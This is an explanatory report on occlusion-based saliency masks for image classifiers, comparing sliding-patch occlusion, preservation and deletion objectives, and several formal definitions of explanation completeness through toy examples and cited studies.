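# Do occlusion-based saliency masks capture all the evidence an image classifier uses?

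## How hiding parts of an image is used to explain a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as dog breeds or stages of a disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples instead of following rules that someone wrote down. An occlusion-based saliency mask is one way to explain a single decision. A researcher or a search program hides parts of the picture, runs the classifier again, and marks either the parts that preserve the decision on their own or the parts whose removal changes it. The marked parts may be all the evidence the classifier used, or only enough of it to reproduce the decision.

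### Labels, masks and fillers

A classifier f takes an image x, an array of pixel values, and returns a number f_c(x) for each class c. This number is normally a probability, and the probabilities over all classes add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the label, and its probability is the confidence.

A mask m is a map with the same height and width as the image. Each of its values lies between 0 (hidden) and 1 (kept). A binary mask contains only zeros and ones, while a soft mask also has values in between. Something must also stand in for the hidden pixels, because the network takes a full rectangle of numbers. This replacement is the filler, b. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score input features, call it the reference or baseline. Two edited images follow, where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel:

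- masked-in image: x⊙m + b⊙(1−m), in which only the marked region is visible;
- masked-out image: x⊙(1−m) + b⊙m, in which the marked region is hidden and the rest is visible.

If the filler is black, b is zero everywhere and the two formulas simplify to x⊙m and x⊙(1−m). A soft mask blends the image with the filler. For example, with a grey filler of 128 and a mask value of 0.25, a pixel of brightness 200 becomes 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 128 = 146 in the masked-in image and 182 in the masked-out one.

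Methods differ in what they use to fill the hidden area. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits many of these methods into one framework, lists three fillers from earlier work by Fong and Vedaldi: a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) used noise with the same average and spread as the image's pixels in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*. No filler is neutral, since a classifier may, for example, treat a plain green patch as evidence of grass.

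Many explanation methods produce a heat map, which gives every pixel a score. Thresholding turns the heat map into a mask by setting pixels at or above a cut-off to 1 and the rest to 0. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) uses a cut-off of 0.5 to locate objects. Other researchers compute a separate cut-off from the values in each map. A high cut-off leaves weakly scored evidence out of the mask, even if the heat map included it.

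A soft mask with a value of 0.5 everywhere dims the whole picture without selecting any part of it, yet it counts as small if size means the sum of the mask's values. Formby and colleagues therefore trained their mask generator with a penalty that pushes most values close to 0 or 1.

### The sliding patch

The oldest procedure comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to know whether a network trained on 1.3 million photographs was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. The usual version runs as follows:

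1. Run the classifier on the intact image and record its confidence, f_c(x).
2. Cover a small square in one corner with the filler, usually grey, and run the classifier again.
3. Record the drop: f_c(x) minus the new probability of the same class.
4. Move the square along by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeat until the squares have covered the whole picture.
5. Write each drop at the position of its square. The result is a heat map, highest where covering the image cost the most confidence.

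Zeiler and Fergus plotted the remaining probability instead of the drop, which gives the same information. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face covered and the ball visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest internal feature they examined responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

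The method is still in use. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation*, a 2026 study, used a grey patch 28 pixels wide with a stride of 14. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, those settings would require 225 runs of the classifier. Formby and colleagues compared their own masks with the sliding patch as a baseline. They restored pixels to a blank image in order of importance and measured how fast the classifier's confidence recovered. The scores were nearly the same, at 57.20% for the sliding patch and 57.46% for their masks.

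The main defect of occlusion is that it hides one place at a time. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a two-input network. Its output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so occlusion gives each a score of zero, although together they account for the whole output. Evidence in an image can be redundant in the same way, with separate regions each supporting the same decision.

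This makes small drops hard to interpret. In the skin-lesion study, the peak drop was about 0.6 for vascular lesions but only about 0.015 for dermatofibroma, a benign nodule. The study attributes the low figure to subtle visual features. Redundant evidence would also give a low figure, since a patch that covers part of a lesion leaves the rest visible. The heat map alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

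### What is enough, and what must go

Later methods let the hidden region take any shape. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), by Fong and Vedaldi, describes two ways to find a mask. In the notation above, the goal of the "preservation game" is to find a small m that keeps f_c high on the masked-in image, and the goal of the "deletion game" is to find a small m that makes f_c low on the masked-out image. A region is sufficient if the classifier still gives the original label when everything else is hidden, and necessary if hiding it changes the label.

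The smallest region sufficient for a classification can look very different from the smallest region whose removal destroys it. Dabkowski and Gal show this with a photograph of several seals. The smallest sufficient region they found contains part of one seal, including some of the face and whiskers. The classifier still returns "seal" with over 90% confidence, though they say a person would struggle to recognise the animal from this region. The smallest region whose removal destroys the decision is much larger and also includes the evidence for the other seals.

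Either answer can leave out evidence the classifier used. Suppose a classifier can recognise a dog from its head alone or its body alone. A mask that answers the first question can then leave out the body, even though the body also supported the decision. Losing the label requires hiding both, so the second question gives the fuller answer in this case.

An occlusion-based saliency mask does not always capture all the evidence a classifier uses. Suppose a label depends on the head and the body together. Hiding the head is enough to lose the label, so the mask leaves out the body, even though the smallest region sufficient for the label must contain both.

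Even together, the two masks can miss evidence the classifier uses. For example, a classifier might give the label "dog" whenever the head is visible, and also whenever the body and tail are both visible. If the head is smaller than the body and tail combined, the smallest region sufficient for the label is the head. If the tail is smaller than the body, the smallest region that removes the label when hidden is the head and tail. Neither mask includes the body, although the body and tail together are enough for the classifier to give the label. Both masks omit the body because a search for the smallest region excludes any part that isn't needed to preserve or remove the label.

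Formby and colleagues accept this limit for their masks, which they present as sufficient for the prediction but not as a full account of it. Their results are consistent with the classifier also using evidence outside the mask. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, their classifier correctly labelled 73.81% of intact images but only 67.04% of masked-in ones. Some of that loss may come from the noise filler rather than from missing evidence. On ImageNet, which is larger, the gap was under two percentage points.

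### Scans with several lesions

A mask that omits part of the evidence can mislead in medicine, though it may not matter in a holiday photograph if the mask shows a dog's head but not its body. Diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, produces several kinds of damage at once, including small bleeds and fatty deposits, and a doctor who sees one marked area may take it for the whole finding.

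González-Gonzalo, Liefers and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative augmentation of visual evidence for weakly-supervised lesion localization*, worked on this problem with photographs of the retina. They started with heat maps from other methods, which tend to show only the lesions that most influence the output. They thresholded the map, filled in the marked areas using the surrounding tissue, and ran the classifier again. If the predicted severity was still high enough for referral to a specialist, they made a new heat map of the edited image and repeated the process, for up to 20 rounds. The final map was a weighted sum of the maps from all rounds, with less weight on later rounds.

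They compared the maps with lesions that experts had outlined on 75 images the classifier had graded as needing referral. At an average of ten false alarms per image, the heat-map method that did best on average found 93% of soft exudates (pale patches on the retina), up from 67%, and 74% of haemorrhages, up from 65%. The relative gain averaged 11.2% across all the diseases, networks and heat-map methods tested, but some of the coarser or noisier maps got worse for certain lesions.

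The experts' outlines show where the disease is, which may not be what the classifier used. The repeated runs give more direct evidence of what it used. Whenever the classifier still classified the edited image as needing referral, it was responding to something outside the areas already marked, unless the filling-in had created new signs of disease.

### Completeness as a sum

"Completeness" in this report means coverage of all the evidence the classifier uses, a notion for which researchers have several rival definitions. The word also has an older, established sense in research on attribution, the practice of giving each pixel a score for its contribution to the output. There it is a rule about addition. If a_i is the score of pixel i and b is the baseline image, the scores must satisfy

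Σ a_i = f_c(x) − f_c(b).

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that their method, integrated gradients, obeys this rule. The method follows a straight path from the baseline, usually a black image, to the real image and adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel along the way. They called the rule a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". Other authors call it efficiency, local accuracy or summation-to-delta.

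A map can pass this check and still give a score of 0 to an input that the output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves discuss a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0. The output is 1. Integrated gradients gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, which add up to the output. Yet hiding the second input by setting it to 0 would lower the output to 0. The Shapley value, another established method, gives each input a score of one half, and these scores also add up to 1.

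*Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rule is too weak to serve as a criterion on its own. Any map whose scores do not sum to zero can be made to obey it by multiplying every score by the required total divided by the actual sum. This works even for a map that gives every pixel the same score and so explains nothing. If the multiplier is positive, the ranking of the pixels does not change, so a mask made from the top fifth of them stays the same. Haddad and colleagues add that several methods not designed to obey the rule do well in tests of explanation quality, so a good map does not have to obey it either.

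Their alternative applies the rule to parts of the image. They cover random patches with black, run the classifier on what remains, and require the scores of the visible pixels to add up to the output for that edited image minus the output for an all-black one. In general, no map satisfies this requirement for every edited image at once, so they compute the map with the smallest overall squared error. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a standard convolutional network, the basic version scored 51.41 on a test that combines restoring and removing pixels in rank order, compared with 46.74 for the best of the twelve rival methods.

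Redundant evidence shows why the demand has to be soft. Suppose the output for "dog" is 0.8 for the intact photograph, 0.8 with the head covered and 0.8 with the body covered. If scores cannot be negative, all three sums hold exactly only when the head and the body get zero and the background gets the full 0.8. If we add an edited image with both covered, for which the output is near zero, the scores can only satisfy the sums approximately. For the two-input network of Shrikumar and colleagues, with edited versions showing the first input, the second and both, the squared error that Haddad and colleagues use is smallest when each input scores 0.75. Both pieces of evidence then appear in the map, but the scores add up to 1.5 for an output of 1, which breaks the original rule.

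## Four definitions of a complete mask

The summation rule restricts the scores in a heat map but doesn't determine which region a mask should mark. Four later definitions of completeness address that question more directly, and a mask can meet one definition but fail another.

A small example shows where the definitions disagree. Suppose a photograph of a dog contains three patches that matter, A, B and C, and a classifier's confidence in the label "dog" is 1 when at least two of them are visible and 0 otherwise. The classifier treats the patches alike, so a mask that marks only A and B leaves out a third of the evidence.

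### Recovering the output

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, took the word "completeness" from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement. They treat "image x has label a" as a statement that is true to the degree f_a(x), the classifier's probability for that label, and they treat the heat map as its proof. The test works as follows:

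1. Rank the n pixels by their scores in the heat map.
2. Keep the s highest-ranked pixels, turn the rest grey, and record the probability of label a.
3. Repeat for every s from 1 to n and take the average, g.

The heat map is α-complete if

g ≥ α · f_a(x).

Its completeness score is g divided by f_a(x), capped at 1, with a small adjustment for labels whose probability is close to zero. In one example, the classifier gave an ImageNet photograph the label "desk" with a probability of 0.67. Three heat maps had averages of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.43, so their scores were 0.97, 1 and 0.64. The average of 0.70 is higher than the probability for the whole photograph, so the classifier gave some of the partly grey versions a higher probability of "desk" than it gave the original.

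If each patch in the three-patch example is one pixel, revealing one patch gives a probability of 0, and revealing two or three gives 1. The average is 2/3 for every ranking, so every heat map scores 0.67. The score falls short of 1 because one patch is never enough for this classifier, not because evidence is missing.

If the image also contains seven patches of grass, which the classifier ignores, a heat map that ranks A, B and C first scores 0.9, because nine of the ten steps show at least two useful patches. A heat map that ranks A and B first, then all the grass, and C last also scores 0.9. The score therefore measures sufficiency. It is high when the top-ranked patches quickly restore the output, regardless of how much evidence is ranked lower.

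### Sufficient and necessary at once

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, add a condition on the rest of the image. Write N(x) for the label the classifier gives to image x. A region is a complete explanation if

- N(masked-in image) = N(x), so the region is sufficient;
- N(masked-out image) ≠ N(x), so the region is necessary;
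- no smaller region inside it meets both conditions.

The definition is still in use. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) find such regions in scans that a classifier labels as diseased, then use the pixel values from those regions to edit a scan labelled healthy until its label changes.

Under the necessity condition, a complete explanation must include some redundant evidence. The earlier classifier can recognise a dog from its head alone or its body alone, so a complete explanation must contain both.

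The requirement that the region be minimal keeps out the grass, but in the three-patch example it also keeps out evidence that other evidence can replace. Any two of the patches A, B and C together give "dog", and no single patch does. The regions {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} are therefore each a complete explanation, because each gives "dog" and the patch left out does not. Only {A, B, C} covers all the evidence, and it fails the requirement because it contains smaller regions that meet both conditions.

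Kelly and Chockler prove that any two complete explanations of an image overlap if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that revealing more of the image never takes the label away. For example, {A, B} and {A, C} share patch A. Real image classifiers often aren't monotonic. In one of their photographs, a small region was enough for the label "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt, and revealing the whole photograph changed it back to "ladybug".

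A region can also keep the label while losing nearly all the confidence. The classifier labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but gave the small sufficient region that Kelly and Chockler found for it a confidence of only 0.04. They therefore introduce two stricter variants. A δ-complete explanation requires the masked-in image to keep at least a fraction δ of the original confidence. Their formal definition applies the same minimum to the new label of the masked-out image, but their algorithm checks only the masked-in one. A 1-complete explanation requires the masked-in image to have the same confidence as the original.

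The washbasin photograph shows how different these can be. The classifier's confidence was 0.757 on the δ-complete region, higher than on the whole picture. To bring it down to 0.6, Kelly and Chockler had to add pixels, which they call adjustment pixels, until the region covered 82% of the image. A 1-complete region may therefore include evidence against the label, or pixels that merely dilute the evidence for it.

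Matching the original confidence doesn't guarantee full coverage either. In the three-patch example, {A, B} gives the full confidence of 1, so it is 1-complete without C. A region could also match the original confidence exactly while leaving out one patch that raises it and another that lowers it by the same amount.

### Every feature that counts

The definition closest to full coverage comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*. They assume that each pixel i holds some amount of predictive information for the classifier, φ_i, which is zero or more. The predictive set I contains every pixel with φ_i above zero, and the attributed set M contains every pixel that the heat map scores above zero. The heat map is complete if I ⊆ M, which means that every predictive pixel has a score. When some are missing, the degree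 of completeness is the share of the information covered:

completeness = (sum of φ_i over pixels in both M and I) / (sum of φ_i over all pixels in I).

If the three patches hold equal amounts, a mask of A and B scores 2/3 and a mask of all three scores 1. The 2/3 matches the figure from Gupta and colleagues' test only by coincidence. Adding the seven patches of grass raises their figure to 0.9 but leaves this one at 2/3. A mask of the entire photograph would also score 1, so Li and colleagues use a second measure, the share of the heat map's total score that falls on predictive pixels. They call this soundness, and it corresponds to the precision of a mask.

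Li and colleagues hold that each classifier has exactly one correct φ, but they call it "inaccessible" because finding it would require a complete understanding of how the classifier works. To compare heat maps without φ, they assume that if the classifier performs better on one set of pixels than on another, the first set contains more predictive information.

For some classifiers no φ can satisfy this assumption. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog from patches A and B together, or from C and D together, but from no other pair. A and B work while B and D fail, so φ_A + φ_B must exceed φ_B + φ_D, which means A must hold more information than D. But C and D work while A and C fail, so D must also hold more than A, which is a contradiction. No fixed amount per patch can represent this evidence, because it belongs to pairs of patches.

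Logic-based explanations don't use amounts. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) studies classifiers that make a yes-or-no decision from yes-or-no features. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of an example's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. The complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". In the paper's example, a college admits Greg, and the complete reason is that he passed the entrance exam and had either applied before or worked before.

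For the three patches, the complete reason is "A and B, or A and C, or B and C". A single mask can cover all three patches, but it can't show how the classifier combines them. The mask would look the same if the classifier needed all three patches, or if any one of them were enough.

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022), from the same line of work, offers a definition of "used" that a mask can show. It treats an explanation as a minimal sufficient set, and calls a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one explanation and necessary if it occurs in all of them. In the three-patch example, A, B and C are all relevant and none is necessary. In the earlier example of a classifier that needs either the head or both the body and the tail, all three parts are relevant, including the body, which both of the smallest masks left out.

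*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a 2022 overview, states that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision. Listing every region of either kind would therefore yield the same features. The result depends on considering every possible content for the hidden pixels. It can fail with a single filler and a classifier that isn't monotonic, and Kelly and Chockler note that a sufficient region and a necessary one may then not overlap.

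### The classifier and the data

Zhang, Lee and Wang (2024), in *Comprehensive Attribution*, define completeness by what remains outside the mask. Their definition uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty. If half the photographs in a collection show dogs, the uncertainty about the label y of a randomly chosen photograph is H(y) = 1 bit. H(y | z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing z. An ideal mask meets two conditions:

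- sufficiency: H(y | masked-in image) = H(y | x);
- completeness: H(y | masked-out image) = H(y).

Under the completeness condition, someone who sees only the masked-out image can do no better than guess from how common each class is. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) introduced a weaker version earlier for text, where a program selects the words that support a label. It requires uncertainty about the label to be higher given the unselected words than given the selected ones, by at least a fixed amount, so the unselected words may still contain some information about the label.

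In Zhang and colleagues' conditions, y is the true label of the photograph and not the output of the classifier. The verdict on a mask therefore depends on the data. Consider two collections of photographs, each with equal numbers of dogs and other subjects:

- In the majority collection, each of the patches A, B and C looks dog-like in half the photographs, independently of the others. The photograph shows a dog exactly when at least two patches look dog-like.
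- In the paired collection, A and B look dog-like in every photograph of a dog and in no other photograph. C looks dog-like in half the photographs of dogs and in half of the rest.

The two-of-three classifier labels every photograph in both collections correctly. In the majority collection, whether C looks dog-like is enough to predict whether the label is "dog" with 75% accuracy. Seeing C lowers the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to about 0.81, so a mask of A and B is incomplete. In the paired collection, C gives no information about the label, so the uncertainty stays at 1 bit and the same mask is complete. Yet the classifier does exactly the same thing with a photograph of three dog-like patches in both cases.

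Chen, Janizek and colleagues describe the same split in research on Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They trained a simple model that used a person's age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index (BMI), to predict whether the person would die within five years. One way of computing Shapley values gave BMI no credit. Another, which fills in missing inputs with values that are likely given the known ones, gave BMI credit because it is correlated with inputs the model used.

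Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. A person refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responded to. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response may care little about any one model and would rather see every gene that carries the information. Sarpong and Commey draw the same distinction in their survey and recommend that every paper using Shapley values state which version it computes.

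The same choice applies to masks. If a classifier recognises dogs by the head alone, a mask of the head covers everything the classifier used. But that mask fails Zhang and colleagues' completeness condition, because the body outside it also shows that the animal is a dog.

Conversely, a classifier can depend on something that reveals nothing about the label by itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example in which a model must predict a number Y from two inputs, X₁ and X₂. X₂ is unrelated to Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two inputs, which cancels X₂ and recovers Y exactly. An input like X₂, which improves predictions but isn't predictive by itself, is called a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather or an object in front of the main subject could be suppressors in photographs.

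A "mask" that marks only X₁ meets the completeness condition, since X₂ alone leaves the uncertainty about Y unchanged. It fails the sufficiency condition, because X₁ without X₂ is a distorted version of Y, so the sufficiency condition is needed to detect that X₂ is missing. By contrast, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively defines a feature as important if it has a statistical association with the true label, which makes X₂ unimportant.

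Haufe and colleagues conclude that cases like this call into question the idea of a model "using" a feature. Suppose Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, so X₁ is −2 and the model's output is 1. If X₂ rises to 5 in the world, X₁ falls to −4 and the output is still 1. If a researcher instead overwrites X₂ with 0 and leaves X₁ alone, the output drops to −2. Occlusion overwrites features in this second way, so it would count X₂ as used.

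### How the definitions are related

The table applies each definition to two masks for the two-of-three classifier. For the average probability, the marked patches come first in the ranking.

| Condition | Concerns | A and B marked | A, B and C marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability as patches appear | classifier | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Minimal region that is sufficient and necessary | classifier | met | not met |
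| Share of predictive information covered | classifier | 0.67 | 1 |
| Nothing about the true label left outside | data | depends on the collection | met |

One of the two masks meets full coverage but not Kelly and Chockler's definition, and the other meets their definition but not full coverage, so neither implies the other. The classifier that uses only the head shows that full coverage doesn't imply Zhang and colleagues' condition, and the paired collection shows that their condition doesn't imply full coverage.

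Some implications do hold under extra assumptions. Suppose a δ-complete region has k of the image's n pixels, a heat map ranks those pixels first, and revealing more pixels never lowers the classifier's confidence. From step k onwards, confidence is at least δ times its value on the full image, so Gupta and colleagues' score is at least δ(n − k + 1)/n. For a region that covers a tenth of a large image, with δ = 0.9, this bound is about 0.81. The reverse doesn't follow. A heat map that ranks a dog's head first can score highly even if the head isn't necessary because the body would also be enough for the label.

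Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, show when statements about the classifier become statements about the data. They hide pixels by drawing replacements at random from a chosen distribution and averaging the classifier's output. Write f_S(x) for the average output when only region S keeps its original pixels, and f_∅ for the average when no region does. Then, for a small tolerance ε:

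- S is ε-sufficient if f_S(x) is within ε of f(x);
- S is ε-necessary if hiding S, and keeping everything else, brings the average output within ε of f_∅.

This version of necessity is about the size of the output, while Kelly and Chockler's requires only that the label change.

Bharti and colleagues then assume that the replacements follow the true distribution of the hidden pixels given the visible ones, and that the classifier returns the true probability of the label. Under these assumptions, a sufficient region predicts the true label about as well as the whole image does, and the expected label given only the pixels outside a necessary region is close to its average over the whole collection. The second property is close to Zhang and colleagues' completeness condition, but applies to a single image.

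In the three-patch example, whether {A, B} is necessary depends on the replacements. With a blank filler, hiding A and B takes the output from 1 to 0, the same as hiding everything, so {A, B} is necessary. With replacements drawn from the majority collection, keeping only C gives an average output of 0.75, compared with 0.5 when nothing is kept, so {A, B} is not necessary for any tolerance below 0.25. With replacements from the paired collection, both averages are 0.5, and {A, B} is necessary again. The classifier is the same in all three cases, and the results for the two collections match those of the entropy condition.

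### Deciding what counts as used

Researchers can't observe the full set of evidence a classifier used, so they can't check a mask against it. Instead, they infer the evidence by hiding pixels and running the classifier again. The result depends on how much of the output they require a region to preserve and on what they replace the hidden pixels with.

*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) counts a set of regions as sufficient if it keeps more than 90% of the original score when everything else is blurred. The choice of cut-off can change which evidence appears in a mask. Suppose the two-of-three classifier had a confidence of 0.8 with two patches visible and 0.95 with three. Two patches are enough to keep half of the original confidence, but keeping 90% means staying above 0.855, which takes all three. Patch C would therefore be in every minimal region with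 the 90% cut-off, but could be missing from one with the 50% cut-off.

The filler can matter even more. Bharti and colleagues tested a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans they show, the sufficient regions contained one or two of the bleeds but never all, while the necessary regions contained at least part of every bleed. On one scan, hiding all the bleeds lowered the network's output to about 0.64, the same as its output for the average image, so by their definition nothing informative was left.

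The result could be quite different under Kelly and Chockler's definition. If the network assigns the label "bleeding" whenever its output is above 0.5, it would assign that label to the average image too. With that image as the filler, the smallest sufficient region would be empty, as Kelly and Chockler acknowledge for such cases. If the network were also monotonic, no region would be necessary, since even hiding the entire scan would leave the label unchanged. The scan would then have no complete explanation, although Kelly and Chockler state that one always exists. With a filler that brought the output below 0.5, the same network and scan would have a complete explanation.

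## Optimising a mask against one classifier, and what each objective omits

Even with a settled definition and filler, nobody can try every possible mask. A grid of only 28 by 28 cells allows 2⁷⁸⁴ binary masks. Most methods therefore express the goal as a single number, the loss, and change the mask in small steps that lower it. The evidence in the final mask depends on which properties of a mask lower the loss.

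### The general objective

Most of these losses are versions of one formula:

loss(m) = L_in + L_out + λ · area(m) + μ · roughness(m)

- L_in is low when the classifier keeps its original output on the masked-in image.
- L_out is low when the classifier loses that output on the masked-out image.
- area(m) is the average mask value, from 0 to 1, and λ is the price of marking more of the picture.
- roughness(m) adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. It discourages speckled masks, which can change the output through their own pattern.

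A preservation objective leaves out L_out, and a deletion objective leaves out L_in. The program optimises the mask by gradient descent. At each step, it computes how a small change in each mask value would affect the loss, then adjusts all the values slightly to lower the loss. This requires soft masks, because a binary value can't change by a small amount.

### "A or B" and "A and B"

Two toy classifiers show what each objective omits. Suppose a photograph of a dog contains patches A and B, each covering a tenth of the picture. Both classifiers choose among 20 classes and ignore the rest of the photograph. The first classifier's confidence in "dog" is 0.95 if at least one patch is visible, while the second's is 0.95 only if both are. Otherwise, each classifier's confidence is 0.05.

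Let L_in be minus the confidence on the masked-in image, let L_out be the confidence on the masked-out image, and set λ to 1 and μ to 0. The table gives the loss for each mask. The preferred mask in each group of three is the one with the lowest loss.

| Classifier | Patches marked | Preservation | Deletion | Both objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | none | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| A or B | A | **−0.85** | 1.05 | 0.10 |
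| A or B | A and B | −0.75 | **0.25** | **−0.70** |
| A and B | none | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| A and B | A | 0.05 | **0.15** | 0.10 |
| A and B | A and B | **−0.75** | 0.25 | **−0.70** |

Preservation marks one patch for the "or" classifier and both for the "and" classifier, while deletion does the reverse. The sliding patch gives both A and B a score of zero for the "or" classifier and 0.90 for the "and" classifier.

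With both objectives in the loss, the mask covers A and B for either classifier (the values in the last column are the same), so it can't show whether one patch would have been enough. The mask can still omit evidence for the two-of-three classifier, because covering A and B satisfies both objectives without C.

### How the area penalty ends the search

Marking another region lowers the preservation loss only if it improves the output by more than λ times the region's area. For the "or" classifier with A already visible, adding B leaves the confidence unchanged and adds a penalty of 0.1. Any smaller positive λ reduces the penalty, but adding B still raises the loss. At λ = 0, the masks "A", "A and B" and "the whole photograph" all have the same loss. No value of λ therefore makes the preservation objective favour a mask that includes B but leaves out the background.

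Real classifiers often respond a little to extra evidence. If adding B raised the confidence from 0.95 to 0.97, the search would include B if λ were below 0.2 and omit it if λ were above 0.2. The mask's boundary would then depend on the researcher's choice of λ as well as the classifier's behaviour.

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, show the effect on ResNet-18, a standard network. With a heavy area weight, their mask for a photograph of a dog kept only about 5% of the pixels, and their mask for a single otter kept about 2%. When they lowered the area and smoothness weights for another dog photograph, the mask grew to include more of the animal and some background, and eventually the whole dog. The larger mask doesn't establish that the classifier used the whole dog, because a lower area weight also lets in pixels that contribute nothing.

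Suhail and colleagues' loss also requires the masked-in image to reproduce the activity of five of the network's layers. A second piece of evidence can alter that activity even when it no longer changes the label's probability. In a photograph of several otters, the mask marked parts of each one. Matching the internal activity may explain this, but they did not test the loss without that requirement.

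### Early methods, 2017 to 2022

In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi mainly used the deletion objective. They optimised a new mask for each photograph, with 300 steps of gradient descent against the GoogLeNet classifier. Each mask started as the smallest central circle that, when blurred, lowered the score nearly as much as blurring the whole picture.

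That starting point helps with redundant evidence. In the table, marking A alone gives the "or" classifier a higher deletion loss than marking nothing (1.05 against 0.95), so a search that started with an empty mask and added one patch at a time would stop immediately. Starting with both patches hidden, the search keeps both hidden because uncovering either one restores the label.

In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Blurring each object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the classifier. The jar could still have been part of the evidence, because if a classifier requires two patches together (an "and" classifier), a deletion mask needs to cover only one of them.

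Dabkowski and Gal wanted a single region that was both sufficient and necessary, so their 2017 loss contains all four terms. Its two classifier terms are

−log f_c(masked-in image) + 5 · f_c(masked-out image)^0.3.

The exponent of 0.3 increases the incentive to remove weak remaining evidence. Lowering the masked-out probability from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces the second term by about 1.4, compared with about 0.25 without the exponent.

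A second network, trained on 250,000 photographs, produced masks directly at more than a hundred images per second, instead of optimising each one separately. Each classifier needed its own masking network. In 30% of the training cases, the requested class wasn't in the picture and the network was rewarded for an empty mask. Without these cases, it ignored the requested class and always marked the most prominent object.

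Dabkowski and Gal argued that masks optimised for one photograph overfit to it, while a network trained to produce masks captures the classifier's general behaviour. This is a drawback when explaining a single decision, because the network can mark what the classifier usually relies on for a class and miss unusual evidence in that photograph.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, objected that the terms of the loss have no common unit, so the meaning of any particular λ is unclear. They instead fixed the mask's area at a chosen fraction a of the image and searched for the smooth mask of that size with the highest score on the masked-in image. They repeated this for different values of a and reported the smallest area whose mask reached a set threshold, usually the score of the intact image.

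This gives the search a definite stopping point. If the optimiser has found the best mask of every size, no mask smaller than the chosen one reaches the threshold. But they tried only six areas, from 5% to 80%, so if the true minimum were 21%, the method would return 40%. For a photograph of a porcupine, preserving about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than the whole picture. With the deletion objective, they had to blur about 20% to lower the score to that of a fully blurred picture.

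A researcher can also let the area grow past the stopping point and see what enters the mask. This would not reliably reveal B for the "or" classifier, because with room for two patches, "A and B" and "A and some background" both give 0.95. Fong and colleagues used the raw class score, before the network converts it into a probability. This score is not capped at 1, so a second piece of evidence can still raise it. In photographs of impalas and spiders, they observed evidence from several objects accumulating as the area grew.

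They also found that larger masks always scored at least as high as smaller ones in 98.45% of ImageNet validation photographs. They tested only mask areas below the stopping point, so the result doesn't measure evidence that the smallest sufficient mask left out.

### Asking for an uninformative remainder

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, changed L_out. They trained a network that produces a separate mask for each class, all at once. During training, they merged the masks of all the classes labelled in a picture and hid the merged region. L_out then pushed the classifier's output on the rest of the picture towards equal probabilities for every class.

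Making the classifier's output uniform requires more than changing its label. Suppose that hiding part of a dog lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.30 and raises "cat" to 0.40. The label has changed, but a uniform output over 20 classes would give each class 0.05, so the mask must grow until it also covers whatever kept "dog" at 0.30.

Requiring a near-uniform output can also make the mask cover too much. If hiding the dog leaves a bicycle in view and the classifier predicts "bicycle" with a confidence of 0.90, only a mask that also covers the bicycle can bring the output close to uniform. Merging the masks solves this when the training labels include the bicycle. When they don't, the loss rewards covering the bicycle even though it isn't evidence for "dog".

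A uniform prediction on the remaining image doesn't guarantee that the mask covers all the evidence either. For the "and" classifier, hiding A alone can bring all 20 classes to a probability of 0.05. The masked-in term adds B to the mask.

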